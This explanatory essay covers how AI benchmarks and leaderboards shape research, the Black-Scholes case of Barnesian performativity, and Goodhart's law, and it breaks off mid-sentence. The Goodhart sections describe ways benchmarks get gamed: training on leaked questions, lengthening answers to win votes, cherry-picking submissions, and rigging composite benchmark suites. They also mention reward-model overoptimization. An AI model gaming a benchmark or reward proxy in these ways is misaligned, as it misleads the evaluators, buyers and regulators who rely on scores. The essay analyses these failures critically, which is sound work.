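# How Benchmarks and Leaderboards Shape AI Research

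## What benchmarks and leaderboards are, and the question they raise

In AI research, a benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, by benchmark score or by users' votes. The best published score on a benchmark at a given time is called the state of the art, or SOTA, and much of the field's work goes into beating it. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a new method gains acceptance mainly by outscoring the current best on a benchmark that other researchers care about. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the field's "rulers" because they both measure and govern it.

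### Training data and held-out test data

A machine-learning model learns from examples. Its developers give it, say, thousands of images of handwritten digits with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match. A large enough model could get them all right just by storing them, so its score on these images reveals little about how it would handle a new one. Researchers therefore keep some examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and use them only for scoring. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) summarizes the practice in two rules: developers may do anything they like with the training set, and models are ranked by their results on the test set.

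MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, is a simple example of the four parts of a benchmark that Freiesleben and Zezulka identify: a task (say which digit the image shows), a dataset with a fixed split (60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in the usual version), a scoring rule (the share of test images the model gets right) and a public comparison. For some years the comparison was a list on the personal website of Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces a copy from February 1999, with error rates from 12% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for the best neural network. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy (a 0.13% error rate), and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

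The score is an average. Write $f$ for the model, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $n$ test examples with their right answers, and $\ell$ for the rule that marks an answer, which for MNIST gives 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The model's error on the test is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Researchers usually want to know the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average loss over all the examples that the source of the test set could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for using the error on the test set as an estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The examples must be independent draws from a single distribution. There must also be enough examples. If a model errs on 1% of 10,000 images, the standard error of that estimate is about a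 tenth of a percentage point, which is small enough for most comparisons.

Everyday practice makes the condition of independence hard to meet. Statistics textbooks advise researchers to keep the test set locked away until the work is done. But popular test sets are available on the internet and, according to *Datasets*, are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. Researchers use what they learn from one score to build the next model.

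### Fixed tests and users' votes

Most leaderboards rank models by their scores on fixed tests. A prominent one is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, averages scores from nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science, and a general group for factual knowledge and reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, some tests are scored by a program that checks whether the model's work passes, and others by a language model that marks the answer against a rubric.

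Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, has no answer key. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) sets out, the platform collects comparisons from a crowd of users: a user makes a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that a statistical method for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. Each model $i$ receives a rating $r_i$, chosen so that the ratings fit the observed votes as well as possible. On the scale customary in chess,

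$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}.$$

A lead of 25 points on that scale means winning about 54 votes in 100.

The two leaderboards disagreed in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, first of 74 models on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, based on 9.2 million votes on 427 models, it came eighth with 1,502 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. Fable 5.2's exact place means little, because *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gave the same week's ranking with margins of error and had it seventh, in a group of four models within two points of each other. The gap to first place is harder to explain by chance, since the margins were 10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9 for Fable 5.2.

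At least part of the disagreement seems to come from what people asked the models to do. Arena's text leaderboard ranks models on everyday chat, whereas the index consists largely of long technical and office tasks. Who did the judging, voters or answer keys, seems to explain only part of the disagreement, if any, because Fable 5.2 led another of Arena's vote-based rankings, for building web pages, in the same week.

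### Construct and proxy

A benchmark's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K, which OpenAI researchers released in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 school math word problems, each needing a few steps of arithmetic. Almost everyone who uses it wants to know how well a model reasons mathematically in general. Since nobody can measure that directly, they use the share of right answers as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the construct.

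A proxy can go wrong in either direction. A model might recognise the pattern of a familiar type of problem and fill in the numbers, scoring well with little reasoning. It might also reason soundly and lose marks because it wrote its answer in a form the marking program did not accept. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who borrow from the theory of psychological testing, put the general point as a piece of logic:

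$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

Benchmark scores support an inference about models only together with further assumptions. Inferring mathematical reasoning ability from GSM8K scores, for example, involves assuming that school word problems are a fair sample of what "mathematical reasoning" covers, and that models which do well on GSM8K would also do well on other reasonable tests of the same ability. On this view, validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. A high GSM8K score is decent evidence that a model can solve school word problems in English, but treating it as evidence that the model could follow a proof requires many more assumptions.

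### From speech recognition to agents

Surveyors in the nineteenth century cut benchmarks into walls and other stable structures to record heights above sea level. By the 1960s, as Campolo (2025) recounts in *State-of-the-Art*, computer buyers wanted standard problems for comparing rival machines. AI researchers adopted the practice later, from a position of weakness. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter accusing speech recognition engineers of glamour and deceit, and the letter discouraged funders from supporting them.

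Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, found a way round that distrust in 1986. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology build shared speech datasets, and he judged the work he funded by its results on them. One of these datasets was TIMIT, which has 6,300 recorded utterances from 630 speakers, already divided into training and test data. *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church on an unplanned effect of this testing. Researchers who had at first objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour. The arrangement of public data, a hidden test and automatic scoring later became known as the common task framework.

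Accounts differ on how these tests affected funding. According to *Datasets*, Wayne's programme brought money back to speech research during a funding winter that had already begun. According to Quanta Magazine, the most advanced AI failed to beat simple statistical methods in a 1987 DARPA speech test, and this helped bring on a winter. Both could be true if the tests revived spending on statistical speech recognition and discredited the approaches then called AI.

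The practice spread through shared data and prizes. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student, put online a collection of datasets that became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It became popular with researchers because it let them compare their results with earlier ones. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its subscribers' film ratings and drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. To guard against repeated testing, the company used one half of its hidden ratings for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner.

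Most researchers use the name ImageNet for a set of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories, 118 of which are dog breeds. Its yearly contest ran from 2010 to 2017. An eight-layer neural network clearly won in 2012, which led the field to turn to deep learning.

Tests grew broader with language models. MMLU consists of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source software project and runs the project's own tests on the code the model writes. The old split between training and test data also became harder to enforce. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that developers now train on huge crawls of the web, so whoever runs a test can no longer know or control what the model was trained on.

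By 2026 most of the leading tests were for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, consists of 132 changes to make to real software projects, each graded on whether a maintainer would accept it. These tasks take far more work to write than quiz questions, and the sets are small. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0, a 66-task test of command-line work, with 67% when version 5 of the index came out. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of such work, the standard error is close to six percentage points, about sixty times that of a good MNIST result.

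Tests also stop being useful quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. In the same update, the firm gave more weight to hidden test sets to prevent gaming. By version 5, private test sets or held-out answers accounted for 60% of the index.

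Composite indices are partly a response to this turnover, since their publishers can replace the component benchmarks and keep the index's name. The research group Epoch AI publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on it with 166 points, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. An average can hide differences like the one in that title. The choice of component benchmarks also affects the results. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model (one whose developers let anyone download and run it, or plan to) trailed the leader by 3 points. In version 5 the gap was 12 points, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developers had not yet released for download. The best models already available for download were 26 points behind the leader.

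### Who acts on the scores

Researchers use benchmark results to choose methods, and they need good results to publish. Companies cite benchmark results when they announce products. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Hardt notes that chief executives quote their models' MMLU scores to shareholders. Companies also pay to have their models tested. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached an annualised revenue of 100 million dollars.

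Buyers use leaderboards to avoid running their own trials. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* includes a tool that recommends a model based on a buyer's priorities for intelligence, speed and cost. A buyer who consulted only one leaderboard in November 2026 could have chosen Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, depending on which one it was. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the ways regulators can decide whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk.

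Many people therefore have reason to raise scores, and their efforts may affect whether the assumptions linking a score to its construct still hold. Suppose every developer tries to do well on school mathematics problems. Their models might become good at mathematical reasoning, in which case the test would have helped produce the ability it was meant to measure. Or the models might become good at school mathematics problems and little else, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of reasoning than it was before developers aimed at the test. Benchmarks raise the question of which outcome follows when everyone aims at the same test.

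Each possibility has a name from the social sciences. Barnesian performativity is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's term for cases where using a model or theory makes the world more like its depiction. "Model" here means a description of something, such as an economist's equations, not an AI system. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

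## Barnesian performativity and how to recognise it

The idea that a description can change what it describes came to the social sciences from the philosophy of language. In a BBC radio talk in 1956, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some perfectly good sentences are neither true nor false. In the right circumstances, someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not reporting one. Austin called such utterances performatives and contrasted them with constatives, such as "the door is open", which state a fact.

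Austin later gave up the contrast, because stating a fact is also an action. A person who says that the door is open may be informing someone or reminding them. He instead distinguished between kinds of things people do by speaking. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, illustrates them with an epidemiologist who states that the reproduction number of a disease is above 1, meaning that each patient infects more than one other person on average. Uttering the meaningful sentence is a locutionary act. The epidemiologist may also be warning a government, which is an illocutionary act and depends on shared conventions about what counts as a warning. If people stay at home in response, that is a perlocutionary effect, a consequence that comes about through people's reactions to the statement. If enough people stay at home, the reproduction number could fall below 1.

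### MacKenzie's four terms

In 1998, the French sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's term to economics, which he defined broadly to include accountancy and marketing. He argued that economics shapes the economy instead of merely observing it. Because that claim could cover anything from a textbook on a trader's shelf to the redesign of a national economy, MacKenzie (2006) divided it into narrower claims in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a study of finance theory and financial markets.

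| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People in the economy, such as traders or regulators, use an aspect of economics (a theory, model, concept, procedure or data set). |
| Effective performativity | The use has an effect on economic processes. |
| Barnesian performativity | The use makes economic processes more like their depiction by economics. |
| Counterperformativity | The use makes economic processes less like their depiction by economics. |

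Every effective case is also a generic one, and the Barnesian and counterperformative cases are two kinds of effective case. A theory can also be used without having an effect. Game theorists advised on the US auctions of radio spectrum, for example, but MacKenzie reads the historians Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah as suggesting that the auctions would have turned out much the same without them.

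Barry Barnes, a sociologist of science, contributed the idea that some beliefs sustain the things they describe. In 1948 Robert K. Merton had described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a belief that starts out false becomes true because people act on it. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The philosopher Daya Krishna objected in 1971 that a sound bank also stays open only because its customers believe in it. Barnes, in a 1983 article called *Social Life as Bootstrapped Induction* and a later book, treated such loops as what society is ordinarily made of. A metal disc is money if people collectively treat it as money, and a person is a leader if followers regard them as one, so the people who hold these beliefs are not mistaken.

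MacKenzie had two further reasons for avoiding Merton's phrase. "Prophecy" suggests a belief, but an economic model can also be built into software or an office routine, where it can have effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. The new vocabulary also places self-fulfilling cases within a wider class of uses and effects, so a researcher has to show which kind a given case is.

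### The option-pricing case

MacKenzie's main example is a theory of what options should cost. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price (the strike price) on or before a given date. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, worked out how to price one and published their results in 1973.

They reasoned that an option should cost as much as an imitation of it made from shares and borrowed money. Suppose, for simplicity, that a share costs 100 dollars today and will be worth either 110 or 90 tomorrow, and that traders can borrow overnight without interest. An option to buy the share tomorrow for 100 dollars will then be worth either 10 dollars or nothing. A trader can get the same result by borrowing 45 dollars and buying half a share. The half share will be worth 55 or 45 dollars tomorrow, which leaves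 10 dollars or nothing after the loan is repaid. Half a share costs 50 dollars today and the loan covers 45, so the imitation costs 5 dollars. The option should therefore cost 5 dollars too, whatever the chance that the share will rise. If it sold for 6, anyone could sell the option, buy the imitation and keep a dollar without risk. Exploiting price differences in this way is called arbitrage.

Real share prices move all day and by varying amounts, so a trader would have to keep adjusting the imitating portfolio. Taken to the limit of continuous adjustment, the argument gives a formula for the price $C$ of an option that its holder can exercise only on the last day, on a share that pays no dividends:

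$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2), \qquad d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}.$$

Here $S$ is the share's current price, $K$ the strike price, $T$ the time left in years, $r$ the riskless rate of interest, and $N$ the cumulative normal distribution. The volatility $\sigma$ measures how widely the share's price swings. For a share at 100 dollars, a strike price of 100 dollars, one year left and interest at 5%, the formula gives 10.45 dollars if the volatility is 20% and 14.23 dollars if it is 30%.

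Volatility can't be observed directly, but it can be inferred from an option's price by running the formula backwards. If the option in this example trades at 14.23 dollars, its implied volatility is 30%. Since a share has only one volatility, all options on it with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. The model therefore predicts a flat line on a graph of implied volatility against strike price.

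In 1973 the Black-Scholes model described markets badly. Its derivation assumes that trading costs nothing, that investors can borrow the whole price of a share at the riskless rate, and that they can sell borrowed shares without penalty. MacKenzie (2003) points out in *An Equation and its Worlds* that commissions were in fact high everywhere and that US rules forbade buying shares entirely on credit. Black and Scholes had also found only a rough match when they tested their formula on a broker's diaries from the small New York options market, where sellers generally got better prices than the formula implied. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, were even further from the model than New York's had been.

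Traders took up the model partly because Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices that they could use on the trading floor. They used the sheets for what they called spreading, which meant finding two options on the same share where one was expensive relative to the other according to the model, then selling the expensive one and buying the cheap one. Selling tends to lower a price and buying to raise it, so each trade nudged the two prices towards the model's values. According to MacKenzie, the discrepancies had shrunk so much by the second half of the 1970s that they no longer mattered economically.

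The most thorough evidence for this comes from Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had traded options himself and who obtained the exchange's own transaction records. For 1976 to 1978 he found a fit that MacKenzie calls good by the standards of social science. Determining the market price took judgement. The same Polaroid option once traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price apparently stayed at $37.50. Rubinstein used weighted averages and left out trades from the first and last 1,000 seconds of the day, which he considered artificial.

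His test amounted to checking whether the line of implied volatilities was flat. Spreaders made money by finding places where it was not flat and trading on them until it was. Their trading removed the discrepancies that would have counted against the model, which is MacKenzie's best evidence that the model helped to produce its own success.

Use of the model also made some of its assumptions more realistic. Regulators allowed market makers (traders who stand ready to buy and sell) to hedge with shares bought entirely on credit, as long as their holdings stayed close to the hedge the model prescribed. A lawyer for the Chicago exchange recalled that after Black and Scholes he never again heard the word "gambling" used about options, and this new respectability helped the market grow. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the theory succeeded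 because markets changed to suit its assumptions and traders used it in arbitrage, not because it had described an existing pattern of prices.

The model stopped fitting prices well after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones industrial average fell 22.6% in a day. If share prices moved as the model assumes, a fall of that size would be extraordinarily unlikely. Afterwards the flat line became a slope, known as the volatility skew, because options that pay out in a crash became more expensive than the model implies. The skew was still there when MacKenzie wrote almost twenty years later. Traders kept using the theory's vocabulary and its method of imitating portfolios, but market prices no longer followed the original formula.

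The crash may also be a case of counterperformativity. Fund managers had adopted portfolio insurance, a technique based on option theory that is meant to keep a fund's value above a chosen floor. It required them to sell share-index futures as prices fell, and to sell more the further they fell. A few funds could do this safely, but if many did it at once, their selling could deepen the fall and help cause the kind of price movement that is nearly impossible according to the theory. MacKenzie thinks it is impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance added to the crash.

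### Three conditions for a Barnesian claim

A Barnesian claim needs three things to be true, and the option case shows how differently they stand as regards evidence. People use the model. The world moves towards the model's depiction of it. And the use causes the move. If $d$ is the distance between the depiction and the world, on whatever measure suits the case, the condition about movement is a comparison of two dates:

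$$d_{\text{later}} < d_{\text{earlier}}.$$

The condition about cause compares the later world with the same world as it would have been if nobody had used the model:

$$d_{\text{later}} < d_{\text{later, without use}}.$$

Price sheets and traders' testimony show that people used the option formula, and Rubinstein's records can help us judge whether prices moved closer to those it predicted. But we can't observe what Chicago's prices would have been without Black and Scholes's work, so it is harder to tell whether the formula caused any such movement. MacKenzie accepts that certainty about cause "tends to be elusive" and treats the question as a historian would, as one that evidence can inform but not settle.

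Other changes in the same years brought markets closer to the model's assumptions. The sociologist Healy, in a long response to MacKenzie's book in 2006, lists easier credit for buying shares, faster communications and computers, the end of fixed commissions, and the expansion of options trading to more exchanges. He sees these largely as familiar politics and institution-building. He thinks spreading is different because it connects the use of the formula to the particular pattern of prices that the formula predicts. This makes spreading much better evidence of cause than the general fact that finance theory and options markets grew up together.

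A simpler explanation is that the formula was the right way to price options and traders gradually learned it. The model would then have become accurate whether or not anyone used it to look for mispriced pairs. MacKenzie replies that if the formula had simply been correct, the fit should have lasted after the crash. This argument has some force, because the danger of a crash presumably did not begin in October 1987. Options that pay out in a crash were probably already worth more in 1978 than the formula implied, yet the line was flat then. Widespread use of the formula could well explain this, although traders who had never lived through such a crash might have underpriced those options even without the formula.

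The world can move towards a theory's depiction of it and still be far from matching it. The capital asset pricing model, another piece of finance theory, implies that all investors hold the same mix of risky assets, namely the whole market. William Sharpe, who developed the model, was troubled by this prediction because it was so plainly false. Index funds, which grew out of finance theory and hold every share in an index, later became popular and made the prediction "less untrue", as MacKenzie puts it. A Barnesian claim should therefore state how far the world moved and on what measure.

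### Whether causing is enough, and whether any theory would do

The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki objects to calling any of this performativity. When Austin's speaker says "I promise", saying the words does not cause the promise but is itself the act of promising. Publishing an option formula, by contrast, does not amount to trading at its prices. Mäki (2013) argues in *Performativity* that people must first learn the formula, come to trust it and act on it, and that these steps are causes and effects. Engineers similarly use physics to build bridges, and it would make little sense to say that physics performs bridges. Mäki adds that someone who promises 100 euros has promised exactly 100 euros, whereas Barnesian performativity requires only that the world become more similar to the model.

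MacKenzie had already dropped the label "Austinian" for this kind of performativity and renamed it after Barnes. Mäki replies that only the name changed, not the definition. Ortmann defends the broader usage, arguing that Austin himself gave up the contrast Mäki relies on. Perlocutionary effects, which are causal, are also among the things people do with words.

The dispute over who reads Austin correctly has little effect on the option case, because the three conditions are already about causes and Mäki expressly sets aside whether the evidence supports MacKenzie's claims. Mäki's distinction is still useful for leaderboards. A ranking makes a model top-ranked simply by placing it first, but it can make models better at reasoning only by causing somebody to build them differently.

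The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss doubt that arbitrary theories can be self-fulfilling, however many people believe them. MacKenzie largely agrees. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake, that their published formula gave half or double the proper price, and that everyone adopted it without noticing. The resulting prices would not have been stable, because buyers or sellers would have lost money systematically and others would have seen the chance for arbitrage. In the example of the share at 100 dollars, if the option's price doubled from 5 to 10, anyone who sold the option and bought the imitation would make a riskless profit of 5 dollars.

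Healy thinks this concession deserves more weight than MacKenzie gives it. Traders could also have used a faulty formula for spreading, and economists could have tested prices against it, so the match between trading and testing cannot by itself explain why the real formula lasted. Healy thinks it lasted largely because it was a genuine discovery about how to make money under the rules of those markets. Traders who used it did well, and by using it they changed the market. Barnesian performativity is therefore a narrower idea than the slogan that theories create reality. Acting on a depiction can make the world more like it only if the world is able to be that way, and the change will not last long if people lose by acting on it.

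### Naming the referent

Ortmann accepts that scientific work can change what it describes but thinks MacKenzie's typology is the wrong way to describe this. One problem is the distinction between generic and effective performativity. Traders are part of the market, so if they adopt a new model, their behaviour changes and so does the market. It is hard to see how they could use the model without any effect. Another problem is that the definitions fit only economics. Callon once claimed that all science is performative, but astronomers do not create planets by publishing theories about them.

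Ortmann proposes three kinds of performativity. A claim, model or theory is generically performative if circulating it has any effect on the world. It is reflexively performative if that effect reaches its referent, the part of the world it is about, in a way that bears on how accurate it is. Constitutive performativity is the extreme case, in which an utterance creates its own referent, as "I resign" does. The three kinds differ in referent malleability, Ortmann's term for how far an utterance affects its referent.

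In Ortmann's scheme, reflexive performativity covers both Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity. An economist's warning that makes a bank fail is reflexive, and so is an epidemic forecast that prevents the epidemic. MacKenzie's two terms are still needed within this scheme to distinguish benchmarks that bring AI closer to what they depict from those that push it further away.

Ortmann's more important contribution is to require that the referent be stated first, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a case is generic or reflexive. He illustrates this with an argument by a group of philosophers who compared epidemiologists advising the public in a pandemic with doctors advising patients. If a doctor tells a patient that more exercise would lengthen their life, the statement remains as true as before whether or not the patient takes the advice, because the biological link between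 exercise and lifespan hasn't changed. The advice is only generically performative, even though it may change the patient's life. An epidemiological model can be different, because one of its quantities is how far people comply with restrictions. If alarming projections make people comply more, publishing the model changes something the model is about.

The option formula can be read as a description of the prices at which traders in Chicago actually deal, or as conditional advice that a certain price would be rational given these assumptions and this estimate of volatility. On the second reading, the formula does not describe any real market. Even if thousands of traders followed the advice and transformed the market, the conditional would be just as true as before, so the model would be generically performative at most. Ortmann, who credits the idea to the philosopher Eric Winsberg, observes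 that Black and Scholes moved between the two readings in their original paper, which gives traders guidance and also checks the formula against market behaviour.

This objection does less damage to MacKenzie's case than it might seem to. Rubinstein tested the formula as a description of Chicago prices, and MacKenzie's claim is about how well it described them. Once that referent is stated, the evidence of spreading is as relevant to the claim as before. Ortmann himself allows that a model can have different referents in different uses, and be reflexive in one and merely generic in another. But the objection shows how easily a writer can go from arguing that a model changed the market to arguing that it made itself true. Anyone writing about a benchmark could make the same mistake, because its referent could be its own test questions, a broader ability or usefulness at work.

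### Performative power

The effect of a prediction can depend on who makes it. If a well-known economic institute predicts that a bank will fail tomorrow and the news reports it, customers may be queuing outside the bank by noon, whereas the same prediction from a passer-by has no effect. The two predictions differ in what Van Basshuysen (2025), in *Performative Power in Science*, calls performative power, the capacity of a representation (such as a model, prediction or classification) to influence what it represents.

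A representation's power depends on its reach, acceptance and relevance, and it needs all three. Reach is how many people come across it and who they are, acceptance is whether they believe it, and relevance is whether it bears on anything they would do. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar may reach many people and convince them all, and still change nothing if none of them would ever buy cryptocurrency.

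To measure performative power, van Basshuysen would compare the outcome with a baseline, the outcome if nobody had issued the representation. Suppose that without any forecast the chance of a recession is 30%. Suppose also that forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, so that if economists announce a probability $p$, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.$$

The further $f(p)$ lies from 0.3 over the range of possible forecasts, the greater the forecast's power. The baseline is hard to estimate in practice because it requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast. The condition about cause raised the same difficulty for options.

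The example also shows that a performative forecast can be accurate. If economists announced 30%, which would have been right had they kept quiet, they would be wrong, because the announcement would raise the chance to 35%. If they announced 40%, they would be right, since $f(0.4) = 0.4$. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast always exists if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast, and computer scientists have since built on this result in work on performative prediction. Van Basshuysen concludes that a representation can alter its target and still represent it well or badly. He also notes the worry that such a forecast might be right for the wrong reason, because it shaped its target well without showing much understanding of it.

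In van Basshuysen's view, performativity does not in itself harm science. He objects to concentrated performative power, which a representation has when it is very influential but poor evidence. He calls this a monopoly when it involves a single representation, and a tyranny of the majority when many scientists issue similar flawed representations that are powerful together. Both tend to crowd out better work.

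Van Basshuysen's example is a 2010 paper in which the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of national income consistently had negative growth. Politicians used it to justify austerity after the financial crisis, and other economists published results that agreed with it. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and two co-authors found a spreadsheet error and several methodological flaws in the paper. Van Basshuysen treats the paper as a monopoly if it helped bring about austerity, and as part of a tyranny if the studies that agreed with it added to its influence.

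"Concentrated" is a slightly misleading word here, because under van Basshuysen's definition a representation can dominate its field without having concentrated power, as long as its quality matches its influence. An accurate forecast that everyone follows, for example, does not count. Applying the definition therefore requires an independent judgement of quality, and he says that his framework does not supply a test for it. That is a serious gap when a measure's influence may have changed its value as evidence.

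Van Basshuysen would hold scientists responsible for the quality of what they publish and for any harmful effects they could foresee. He would spread responsibility for the power of their work more widely, among universities, journals, the press and political institutions, because scientists seldom control how far their work spreads. Epidemiologists, for example, did not ask for the sudden demand for their forecasts in early 2020. His suggested remedies, such as more varied hiring and a wider range of methods in journals, aim at fair competition for influence. He does not want every view to have equal influence, since a large majority of scientists is sometimes right, as it is about the human causes of global warming.

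## Goodhart's law and what it predicts

People who expect a benchmark to lose its value once developers aim at it usually cite Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks could not set inflation directly, so they tried to control it by managing a measure of the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and income had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could have disturbed any of them, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

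At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, gave his own name to the principle that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper as the first to mention the law. He meant it as a humorous aside and based it on a few observations rather than a theory. In Radix UK's *Big data*, he remarks that he is now better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of academic articles.

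The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. Under Campbell's law, the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, from Texarkana in the United States, private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught them the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell noted that most people thought this scandalous but were still debating whether it was acceptable to tutor pupils on similar questions from other tests. He believed that achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence.

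Most people today quote the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was restating a line by Keith Hoskin, who had written about the history of accountability. Strathern was thinking partly of examinations, whose results distinguish less between students the more everyone expects good results.

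These three statements differ. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and income, and is qualified by the words "tend to". Strathern's is about the quality of a measure and has no such qualification. Campbell adds that the thing being measured may also get worse. A benchmark could therefore fail in Strathern's sense without failing in Campbell's, if models' scores became a poorer guide to their ability while that ability kept growing.

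Strathern's sentence is also too strong if we take it literally. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices that births rise and fall with earlier sales of wedding rings, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. The policy fails because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Populations that washed their hands more had less disease, so governments promoted hand-washing, and the relationship survived. Whether a measure survives as a target depends at least partly on how it is connected to the goal, since hand-washing prevents disease but rings do not produce children.

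### Four ways a proxy can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways pressure on a proxy can break its relationship with a goal. They admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed, and note that the variants often occur together.

The regressional variant requires only an imperfect measure. If a score is ability plus some error, anyone who picks the highest scores will also pick lucky errors. Among fifty equally able models, the one that scores highest on a benchmark is the one its questions happened to suit best.

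In the extremal variant, the proxy works over the usual range and fails beyond it. Suppose that 3% of a test's official answers are wrong. Among models that score around 60%, a higher score is still a sign of more knowledge, but a model can get from 97% to 100% only by reproducing the mistakes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the proxy and the goal can change sharply.

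Causal failure happens when someone intervenes on something that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. On a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, a developer might gain votes by training a model to write longer answers without making them more informative.

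The adversarial variant requires a second party with a different goal. A leaderboard's organisers want to know which model is best, but a developer may just want first place, and might train on leaked questions or publish only the best of several submissions. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

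Combining several benchmarks gives only weak protection against manipulation in practice. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each benchmark in a suite as a ballot that ranks the models, and training for particular benchmarks as an attempt to rig the election. If the organisers combine the ballots by a points system called the Borda count, or by each model's mean win rate, working out how to rig the result is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But with a suite of nine benchmarks, a developer has only 512 combinations to consider.

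### What noise alone predicts

The regressional variant is the easiest to work out. Suppose that the abilities of a population of models have a variance of 100 and that a test adds independent noise with a variance of 25, both with normal distributions. Scores then have a variance of 125. If $G$ is a model's ability and $M$ its score, both relative to the average, a model that scores 20 points above average has an expected ability of

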